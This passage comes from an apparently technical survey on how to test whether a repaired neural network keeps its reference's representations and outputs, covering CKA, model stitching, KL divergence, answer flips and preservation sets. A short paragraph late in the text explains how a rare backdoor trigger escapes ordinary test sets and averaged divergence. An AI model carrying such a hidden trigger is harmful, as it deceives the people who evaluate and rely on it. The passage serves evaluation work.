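CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when probing accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and a weighted version of CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. A repair can have a stricter threshold, since the repaired model usually starts much closer to its reference than a separately trained model is. But the experiment shows that a CKA within the normal range for separately trained models is poor evidence that the layer has kept its information.

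### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. The tester runs an input through the first model's early layers, passes the activations through a fitted map, and feeds the result into the second model's later layers. Both models stay frozen while the tester fits the map. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak) defines the stitching penalty as the combined network's loss minus the intact second model's loss.

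The stitching penalty is measured in the units of the task, so a loss of three percentage points of accuracy is easier to interpret than a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8. Stitching is also less sensitive to activations that the later layers do not need. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can drop the extra neurons. In the variance example, stitching from the repaired model into the reference would expose the fault, because no linear map can recreate the second feature from the first.

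The map has to be simple, because a flexible one could learn the task itself and make almost any two models look compatible. Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formally defines functional similarity relative to what the map can compute. Bansal and colleagues checked their maps by stitching an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers. When a repaired model shares its reference's neuron order, the tester can also plug in the activations without a map.

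*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to fit the map. Task loss matching trains the map so that the combined network gives the right answers, or the same answers as the second model. Direct matching doesn't use the answers. It finds the matrix M that minimizes ‖XM − Y‖, where X and Y are the activations of the first and second models, and the tester runs the combined network only afterwards. In experiments that stitched together image classifiers trained from different starting points, task loss matching gave near-perfect relative accuracy on ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. Direct matching did worse, and the combined network's accuracy collapsed at several layers.

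This makes task loss matching look like the better method, but its success can be misleading. Suppose the second model's layer normally represents an animal's shape, colour and surroundings, while the first model's layer has kept only that it is a cat. No map can recreate the missing details, so direct matching leaves a large error. Task loss matching needs only an activation that the later layers classify as "cat", even if no real photograph would produce it.

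Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers. Late layers of one network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, which is odd if a good stitch means that the layers do the same job. They suggested that the stitching map might be "hacking" the receiving network's later layers with unrealistic activations, but their numerical checks were inconclusive.

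Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. Task loss matching mostly produced abnormal activations, which the detectors could often separate completely from the normal ones. They also compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Task loss matching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 24% of the time in a small vision transformer. Direct matching, CKA and Procrustes distance all identified it 100% of the time.

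Task loss matching can also join models that rely on different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task were still compatible. If one model recognises fire engines by colour and another by shape, a map can turn the "red" signal into the signal for the right shape. The combined network answers correctly until it is shown a red van, which it mistakes for a fire engine. Direct matching doesn't fully solve this problem, since the two signals may vary together across all the images used to fit the map.

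Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore build new inputs by adjusting random noise until the first model's activations nearly match those for a real image. They then fit the map on these inputs, using the second model's responses as the target. If the second model responds to the adjusted noise as it would to the real image, the map still works on ordinary test images. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong correspondence and performance drops. They report that this corrects the misleading results for models that use different cues.

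Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. In the variance example, erasing the unused first feature would leave a large matching error even though the output would still be perfect. Balogh and Jelasity avoid this problem by fitting the map directly and then judging it by the combined network's accuracy. They also note that task loss matching is still useful as negative evidence, because if even this less strict method cannot join two models, the models are probably functionally different at that layer.

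A good stitch doesn't require a high CKA either. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving the network's answers. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Tests of the measures

Ding and colleagues proposed a general way to test similarity measures against behaviour. They collect many representations, take the best-performing one as the reference, and record how much worse each of the others performs. They then check whether ranking the representations by their measured distance from the reference gives the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means larger distances always go with larger differences in performance, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

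Their language tests used BERT models. Some varied the layer or deleted components, with probing accuracy as the standard. Others compared whole models that differed only in their random seeds, using harder questions unlike the training data. These are some of the rank correlations:

| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probing accuracy, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
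| Seed and deleted components | Probing accuracy, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure ranked first in every test. Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it was usually close to the best. The third row is mildly encouraging for repairs, since activations from ordinary inputs still gave some indication of differences on unusual ones. The last two rows are much less encouraging. In a similar test with image classifiers on corrupted pictures, the correlations for Procrustes distance and CKA were only 0.06 and 0.04.

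Balogh and Jelasity found little support for preferring Procrustes distance when they repeated the tests of component deletion and layer depth on two kinds of image classifier and three datasets. Its results were inconsistent, and in one layer test with vision transformers its correlation was not statistically significant. Direct matching, judged by the combined network's accuracy, had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 in all twelve combinations of test, classifier and dataset. These results favor direct matching, but they cover only image classifiers, and probing accuracy is a narrow measure of function.

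*ReSi* is broader, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests compare representation similarity with the models' outputs, one using the difference in accuracy and the other using differences between individual predictions. Three more check whether a measure can separate groups of models whose training differed in the amount of label noise, the artificial clues or the alterations to the inputs. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

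No measure ranked first in every part of *ReSi* either. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even for language, its results varied between tests. For BERT on film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in the models' output probabilities, but at −0.06 with differences in accuracy. In the test with artificial clues, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier and 0.38 for BERT. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, ranked first overall for vision, though its correlation with accuracy differences in the same image classifier was −0.11.

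Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, as a default for language models, and suggest looking at the individual test closest to the reader's question. For a repair, that is probably the test against individual predictions. But no model in *ReSi* is a repaired copy of another, so the benchmark's rankings are only a rough guide to how a measure will perform on a repair.

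More recent tests have not found a single best measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) proposes measures that compare several layers at once, tests them on both *ReSi* and Ding and colleagues' benchmark, and still reports that performance depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues tested whether measures could separate 35 image models by architecture and training method. RSA separated the families best, with a gap of 3.95 standard deviations between within-family and between-family similarity, followed by CKA at 3.91 and a method that matches individual neurons at 3.59. Unrestricted linear maps did less well. This is good evidence that RSA and CKA can be used to identify models built in similar ways, but two models from the same family can still give different answers.

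## What similar representations imply about outputs, and the reverse

Two networks can have identical outputs but quite different representations, or identical representations but different outputs. Both cases can be worked out by hand in a two-layer network with no ReLU, which computes hidden activations h = W₁x from the input x and returns W₂h.

If we replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix, the output stays the same for every input x, because W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x. The hidden activations, however, change from h to Gh.

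Suppose h has two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and G = diag(10, 0.1). The first feature becomes ten times larger and the second ten times smaller, and the new output weights undo both changes. The linear CKA between the old and new hidden layers is

(10² + 0.1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(10⁴ + 0.1⁴)) = 0.71.

The score can fall much further with more features. With 100 such features, multiplying one by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 lowers CKA to 0.10. The rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier works the same way, but in a linear network G can also mix the features.

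The opposite case arises when only W₂ changes, which leaves the hidden layer untouched, as the sign flip did in the earlier one-neuron network. A repair that edits only the late layers therefore gives every earlier layer a perfect similarity score.

### How much freedom the hidden layer has

Braun, Grant and Saxe, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network its lowest possible training error. They call these general linear solutions and distinguish three narrower types. Least-squares solutions ignore any input direction absent from the training data. Minimum representation-norm solutions keep the hidden activations and the output weights as small as possible, and minimum weight-norm solutions do the same for the two weight matrices.

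In general and least-squares solutions, the hidden layer can take almost any form that preserves the information needed to produce the output. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. They call such representations task-agnostic, because the similarities between inputs' hidden activations depend on the choice of weights. In the two minimum-norm types of solution, which have what they call task-specific representations, the training data determines these similarities completely, and the representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

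The type of solution can affect a similarity score more than the function does. Braun and colleagues let networks wander at random through each set of solutions, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Predictions were slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but they depended more on the type of solution. Task-agnostic representations carry information that the task doesn't need, so they can often predict task-specific ones, but task-specific representations predict task-agnostic ones poorly. RSA scores involving task-agnostic solutions fluctuated as the networks wandered, even though the outputs never changed. The scores stayed constant between networks of the same minimum-norm type, but minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions didn't match each other perfectly, even for the same function.

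Robustness to errors in the weights does restrict the representation. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so large activations or large output weights make the network sensitive to these errors. In the example above, suppose W₁ and W₂ both start as the identity matrix and every weight receives an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected squared error in the output is 0.0008 with the original weights and 0.04, or 50 times as much, after the change by G.

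Braun and colleagues prove that, when suitably scaled noise is added to the weights, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected loss. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data restricts the representation in this way. A repaired model could therefore match its reference on clean and noisy test inputs and still be more sensitive to changes in its weights, which matters if someone later rounds them to save memory. Adding small random errors to both models' weights and comparing how quickly the loss rises would test for this with little compute.

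The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations with ReLU gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's label for each training image stayed the same, though its probabilities could change. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them and halving their outgoing weights, or adding neurons that the next layer ignores. These changes could make the representation task-agnostic too. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the original, although duplication did less harm because the errors partly averaged out.

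Networks like these are possible, but ordinary training isn't set up to produce them. It often favours small weights, which may be one reason separately trained networks tend to have similar representations. A repair that edits the weights directly may not favour small weights.

### Close outputs with unrelated representations

If two models' outputs are exactly equal, their last-layer representations must be close. One might hope that sufficiently close outputs also guarantee close representations.

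Language models and many classifiers end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), its embedding, and each possible answer y has a vector g(y), its unembedding. The dot product of the two is the answer's logit, and the probability is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. If two such models give the same probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map connects their embeddings. This is the same freedom that G provided in the linear network. The result needs a "diversity" condition, which roughly means that the embeddings and unembeddings use every available dimension. There must also be more answers than dimensions. GPT-2 meets that requirement easily, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

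Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal. For any positive bound on the KL divergence, however small, two models in this class can meet the bound and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

The construction begins with unembeddings drawn as arrows of equal length in different directions. Each input's embedding is closest in direction to the arrow of its correct answer. Shuffling the arrows among the answers, and moving each group of embeddings with its arrow so that the angle between them stays the same, produces a second model. Every input is still closest to its correct answer, but the neighbouring answers have changed. Lengthening all the arrows while leaving the embeddings in place brings the correct answer's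 probability close to 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. In a numerical version, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

This is possible because KL divergence multiplies each difference in log probability by the probability itself, so unlikely answers add little to the total. Suppose a reference model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9998 for "truck", 0.00019 for "car" and 0.00001 for "horse", and the repaired model swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.0005 nats, although the probabilities of both unlikely answers differ by a factor of 19 between the models. Those small probabilities carry information about how the model arranges its embeddings, such as whether trucks lie nearer to cars or to horses.

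Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one model's embeddings, and between cars and horses in the other's. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a CCA correlation of only 0.55. This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is weaker evidence that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee them either, because the divergence between these models was about 1.1 nats. Their embeddings also had only two dimensions, which makes such rearrangements easier to see and perhaps more likely.

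### Distances that give a guarantee

In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the probability relative to a fixed comparison answer, adjusts for how much this value normally varies, and measures how much the gap between the two models' values changes from input to input. It makes a similar comparison across answers and keeps the largest result. The measure gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones.

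If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score for the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The score is computed after multiplying each model's embeddings by its own unembeddings. Because the score runs from 0 to 1, the bound is informative with 1,000 dimensions only when ε is below 0.0005. Even with two dimensions, where the distance only has to be below 0.25, the CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart.

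The follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure. It subtracts the mean from each model's logits, then takes the root mean squared distance between the two models' logits over all inputs. In the truck example, this distance is 4.2. Making the two unlikely answers ten times less likely in both models would cut the KL divergence to a tenth but leave the logit distance unchanged.

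They prove that the average CCA correlation between the embeddings is at least

1 − d² / (Mμ),

where d is the logit distance and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the M directions they use. With M = 10, μ = 5 and d = 1, the correlation is at least 0.98. If some direction has little effect on the logits, μ is small and the guarantee becomes weak.

KL divergence also gives a guarantee if every answer has a probability of at least some τ, because the squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. But when τ is one in a million, a divergence of 0.001 nats only limits the logit distance to about 870, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice. Language models routinely give tokens tiny probabilities, so a low KL divergence from the reference is poor evidence that a repair has restored the representation.

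The follow-up also tested this by distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified bird images into 33 species, and a linear classifier could also identify an attribute such as crest colour from their embeddings with 92% accuracy. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teachers on species, with 93% accuracy against the teachers' 91%, but a linear classifier on the students' embeddings identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Students trained to minimise absolute differences in logits reached 92% on species and 75% on the attribute.

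This striking difference matters to anyone who repairs a model by training it to imitate the reference. But the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the choice of distance, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Some of their advantage may come from easier training. The embeddings had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work. A repaired model that starts from a damaged copy of its reference may also keep more of the original structure than these students learned. Matching logits also makes the student copy the teacher's noise about unlikely answers along with anything useful.

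### Earlier layers

Both papers by Nielsen and colleagues cover only the last layer. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for earlier layers. The result applies to "minimal" networks, which have no redundant neurons, solving tasks hard enough to need all of those neurons. If a linear map connects two such networks at a late layer, each neuron in the earlier layers of one has a counterpart in the other, except for rare choices of weights.

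Yamins and Nayebi reason backwards through the network. If two layers differed by more than reordering and rescaling, ReLU would switch neurons on and off at different inputs in the two networks, and no linear map could remove the resulting bends in the next layer. The theorem doesn't apply to the linear example at the start of this section because that example has no ReLU. A ReLU network rescaled by diag(10, 0.1) doesn't contradict the theorem either, since Yamins and Nayebi count rescaled neurons as aligned. CKA between the original and rescaled networks could still be 0.71.

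The guarantee weakens quickly when the late layers match only approximately, because the permitted error grows at each step backwards. If the error can double at each of ten layers, the bound on its square grows about a millionfold. An error of 0.01 at the late layer then doesn't guarantee that any neuron in a 1,000-neuron layer ten steps earlier matches its counterpart to within 10%. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether large trained networks are minimal. Their theorem may help explain why networks trained on hard tasks resemble each other, but it can't certify a particular repair.

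### When similar representations do imply similar function

Almudévar and Ortega, in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity, which seems to contradict the two-layer example. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once you have either one, the other adds no information about the right answer, and representationally similar if the other adds no information about the input.

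If the input determines the right answer, then two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer. The reverse does not hold, because a task may need only part of the information about the input. For example, one representation of a photograph could keep the animal and the background, and another only the animal. Both would support the same animal classifier.

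This definition doesn't depend on how a representation stores its information, so a scrambled version counts as identical if it could in principle be unscrambled. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity measure partly because no invertible transformation changes it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define "usable" information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. With linear predictors, for example, scrambled information may no longer count. The implication still holds for usable information if applying two permitted maps in succession gives another permitted map.

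In practice, they score representational similarity as the share of variance in one representation that a fitted map can predict from the other. They score functional similarity by stitching, dividing the combined network's accuracy by the intact network's. Each score is the lower of the values for the two directions. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that functional similarity exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. High functional similarity was also common at low representational similarity, as the theory predicts. The comparisons didn't include transformers or language models.

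The theorem requires perfect similarity, and a repaired model can score just below 1 and still fail completely. In the earlier variance example, the repair kept a large unused feature and erased the small one that the output needed, yet the repaired layer still explains 99% of the variance in the reference layer. The 12,459 comparisons suggest that such failures are uncommon among ordinary image models. A targeted edit could cause one more easily, because it may change one small feature and leave everything else alone.

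### Fixed and refitted output layers

The results don't conflict, because they use "similar" in different senses and make different assumptions about the output layer.

| Work | Similar representations | Similar function | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Similarities between inputs match, or one representation linearly predicts the other | The networks' actual outputs match | Fixed |
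| Nielsen and colleagues | A linear map connects the last layers | The models' actual probabilities are close | Fixed |
| Almudévar and Ortega | Each representation can be recovered from the other | The best permitted predictors do equally well | Refitted, or reached through a fitted map |

Suppose a repair multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer by −1 and leaves the output layer unchanged. As with the swapped neurons earlier, CKA and other measures that ignore reflections still give a perfect score. The two representations are also functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because a refitted output layer would flip the sign of its weights and recover every answer. But the repaired model still has the old output layer. If that layer has no constant terms, an answer of 0.9 "yes" and 0.1 "no" becomes 0.1 "yes" and 0.9 "no", a KL divergence of 1.76 nats.

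The usual similarity measures also assume that the readout is refitted for each model. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readout of one representation agrees with the best linear readout of the other, on average over many possible tasks. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a readout fitted to one model will work on the other. In the random walks described above, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs hadn't changed. Anyone who monitors the reference with a classifier trained on its activations should test that classifier again on the repaired model.

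A repaired model used without refitting has a fixed output layer, so a high CKA or a successful refit doesn't show that its answers are right. If the repair changed only earlier layers and left the later ones identical to the reference's, the tester can still check the outputs by comparing activations neuron by neuron, without aligning them first. If the activations are equal on an input, the outputs are equal too. If they differ just before a final linear layer with weights W, the logits change by exactly W(h′ − h), where h and h′ are the reference's and the repaired model's activations. W may nearly cancel a large difference or amplify a small one enough to matter. If the repair also changed later layers, the tester has to run the whole model.

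Refitting is still useful for finding out why a repair failed. If the repaired model answers badly but a new output layer does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the representations still contain the information and the later layers are using it incorrectly. Retraining those layers may be enough. If the new output layer also fails, the information is missing or is stored in a form that a linear layer can't extract.

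The refitted case also applies when someone will use the repaired model as a base for new classifiers, so matching the reference's outputs is not enough. The students trained on KL divergence would have passed a test on bird species, but a linear classifier for crest colour trained on their embeddings would have done little better than guessing.

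## Measuring the distance between outputs

Outputs are easier to compare than activations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that each position in a classifier's output has a fixed meaning, so "cat" in one model corresponds to "cat" in the other and the outputs don't need to be aligned first. Most measures of functional distance also need only inputs and outputs, so they work even when the tester can't see the weights.

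Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence of similar behaviour than a KL divergence of zero. If the KL divergence between two models is zero on every question in a test, they give identical probabilities and choose the same answers, so they are right on the same questions and their accuracy is equal. But two models with equal accuracy can be right on different questions, choose different wrong answers, or choose the same answers with different probabilities.

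### Loss and accuracy

The task-loss gap is the difference between two models' average losses on a task. Suppose the reference assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the right answers to two yes-or-no questions, and the repaired model assigns them 0.3 and 0.9. Both have an average loss of 0.65, so the gap is zero. But the models favor different answers to each question, and the average KL divergence between them is 0.91 nats.

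A similar cancellation happens in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies, most of them made by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. On ordinary text, the copies' log probabilities looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added. Such noise raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so the average loss hardly changes.

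The accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers, can hide the same cancellation. It also misses changes in confidence. For example, the earlier fall from 0.9 to 0.6 on "yes" raises the loss by 0.41 if "yes" is correct.

### Answer flips

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they fail on the same 100 questions, there are no answer flips, meaning questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. If they fail on entirely different questions, the counts are:

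| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 800 | 100 |
| Reference wrong | 100 | 0 |

There are now 200 flips, and the accuracy gap is still zero. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limits. If both models have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can range from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. At 60% accuracy, this share can be as low as 20%, in which case 80% of the answers flip.

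The compressed models that Dutta and colleagues tested stayed well below these limits but still had many flips. The main comparison covered six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme had a negligible number of flips. When the researchers pruned weights or removed layers instead, flips rose steadily even where accuracy barely changed.

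The gains and losses are nearly equal, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer should more often spoil a right answer than correct a wrong one. Dutta et al. explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average margin of Llama2-70b was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

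In a test where the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, those rates would change 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. For accuracy to stay the same, 30 of the 53 would have to change to the correct option, well above the one in three expected by chance with three options left. Dutta and colleagues say the true share is usually above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. The margin probably explains much, but not all, of the balance.

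They don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. Including these changes would have raised their flip count on MMLU by 43%. Disagreement, the share of questions on which the two models choose different answers, includes them. In the example above, two models that fail on the same 100 questions have no flips but could disagree on all 100.

### Later work on flips and divergence

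Dutta and colleagues found that flips and KL divergence rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, and recommended reporting both. Later work supports this but shows that both metrics give little information about quality when two models are already close.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantized copies of one language model and 41 of another. They divided flips into gains, where only the copy is right, and losses, where only the reference is right. The copy's score is the reference's score plus the gains minus the losses, so 80 flips could mean 80 more right answers, 80 fewer, or no change. Across all the copies, a higher KL divergence went with a lower benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the reference, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, although KL divergence still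 correlated with the total number of flips.

They chose the cut-off for "closest" so that the correlation below it was not significant, which is circular. But the result was much the same when they selected copies by benchmark score instead. These groups had only 16 to 22 models, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

KL divergence is also hard to compare between reports. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured disagreement, or how often the most likely next token changed, in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Disagreement was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0.3 in the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The factor for converting the square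 root of KL divergence to disagreement varied fourfold between models and texts.

The difference comes from averaging. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a few tokens can dominate the average. Suppose one copy has a divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, and another has 1 nat at a single token and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01 nats, but the second copy can change at most one top choice, while the first could change several. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. Within one model and one text, both measures almost always ranked the copies correctly by number of changed tokens.

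Felicio warns that these findings may not carry over to fine-tuning, so anyone who repairs a model with an adapter should check them again. The paper also shows that the same distance can come with very different changes in accuracy. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems, and with nearly the same rate of changed tokens, one pruning method lowered a model's accuracy by 33.3 points and another raised it by 4.8.

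Probabilities can also shift while most answers stay the same. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantized a model that answers questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped and accuracy barely changed, but the yes and no scores could move towards those the model produces when an average image replaces the real one. That may mean the model was relying less on the picture.

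### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the model listed first, so the order of the models determines which changes count most. Suppose a reference model greets users with "Hello" or "Hi" about equally often and insults one in a thousand. Repair A produces a model that says "Hello" almost every time, and repair B produces one that insults one user in five.

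| | Reference | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.400 |
| "Hi" | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.399 |
| An insult | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| KL, reference first (nats) | | 2.75 | 0.22 |
| KL, repaired model first (nats) | | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Repair A looks far worse with the reference first, because it has almost lost an answer that the reference often gives. Repair B looks worse with the repaired model first, because it often gives an answer that the reference almost never gives. Dutta and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues and Felicio all put the reference first, which is sensible for checking whether a copy has kept the original's behaviour. Putting the repaired model first is more relevant to a claim that a repair introduced nothing harmful. Both directions use the same probabilities, so a tester who has them in full can report both with almost no extra work.

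### Whole responses

A tester can apply all these measures one token at a time by feeding both models the same text and comparing their predictions for each next token. This method, called teacher forcing, gives precise results, but it doesn't show what happens when the models generate their own text, because they continue from different texts once they choose different tokens.

If two models choose the same token 99% of the time, independently at each step, their 100-token responses will be identical 37% of the time and their 500-token responses less than 1% of the time. Identical text is usually too strict a standard, because differently worded responses can both be right. Testers therefore tend to check the final answer or ask a judge to score the response.

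When Dutta and colleagues checked final answers to maths word problems, 12–30% flipped under one family of 8-bit and 4-bit schemes, compared with 2–4% for trivia questions. They also had GPT-4 score two-turn conversations out of ten. All six compressed copies of Llama2-70b scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the original's 7.43. This is only moderately strong evidence, because two copies of a smaller model scored about 0.3 points above their original, which Dutta et al. attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

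Checking only the first token can be badly misleading. In one of Bolla and colleagues' runs, a model they had repaired and then trained further got the first token right on 81% of the questions, but only 7 of its 64 full completions counted as correct because most of them fell into repetition.

Random sampling also makes outputs harder to compare. Many systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, two runs will each get about 900 right but differ in correctness on about 180, because the chance of a flip on each question is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1. Finding 180 flips between a reference and its repaired copy would then be no evidence that the two models differ.

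The tester can sample many answers to each question and compare how often each model is right, or have both models always choose the most likely token. The second method removes the deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how much answers change with the software engine, restarts and batching, which gives readers a baseline for judging the effects of quantization. Felicio found that with 16-bit arithmetic, the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of about 1% of steps. At a tie, a tiny change can alter which token is chosen.

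### Which inputs the distance covers

Every functional distance is measured on a particular distribution of inputs, so two models can be close on one set of questions and far apart on another. Klabunde and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences.

Damage to a model may show up only when the test sentences are reworded. When Bolla and colleagues damaged BERT, its accuracy on questions about new subjects in familiar sentences was 65.1%, almost the same as the original's 65.6%. After they changed the sentence structure and the distracting clause, the original scored 53.1% and the damaged model 13.0%.

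Rewording mostly changes answers that already had a small margin. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compares the same model's answers before and after slight changes to French text. For three Qwen3 models, between 83% and 96% of the right answers that turned wrong came from the quarter of questions with the smallest original margins. So a repair that reduces a model's margins without changing any answers may still make it more fragile, and counting flips on the original wording would not detect this.

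Rare triggers are harder to catch. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Even if the test includes one triggered prompt, a divergence of 10 nats on that prompt adds only 0.01 nats to the mean. Reporting the largest divergences alongside the mean would help in that case. If the test includes no triggered prompts, the tester has to guess what the trigger might look like and write prompts that contain it.

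### The preservation set

A repair should change the model's outputs on the task that went wrong, so a large distance from the damaged model on that task may be a good sign. On unrelated inputs, any change is a possible side effect. The tester therefore needs to score the unrelated inputs separately, as a preservation set, because pooling them with the task inputs would mix wanted and unwanted changes.

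Easy questions make a poor preservation set, and including many questions on which the reference is unsure makes the test more sensitive. In one comparison in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the reference gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the changed answers in one 4-bit copy and at least 98% in two 8-bit copies.

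But the set should include confident answers too. The same 4-bit copy changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the reference was at least 90% confident, and these may be the changes most worth reading. Quantization affects a model fairly evenly, whereas a targeted repair could change a confident answer without changing uncertain ones.

Anyone comparing several repairs should use the same preservation set for all of them, because Felicio's results show that the same KL divergence can correspond to quite different numbers of changed answers on different texts.

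### Repairs that beat the reference

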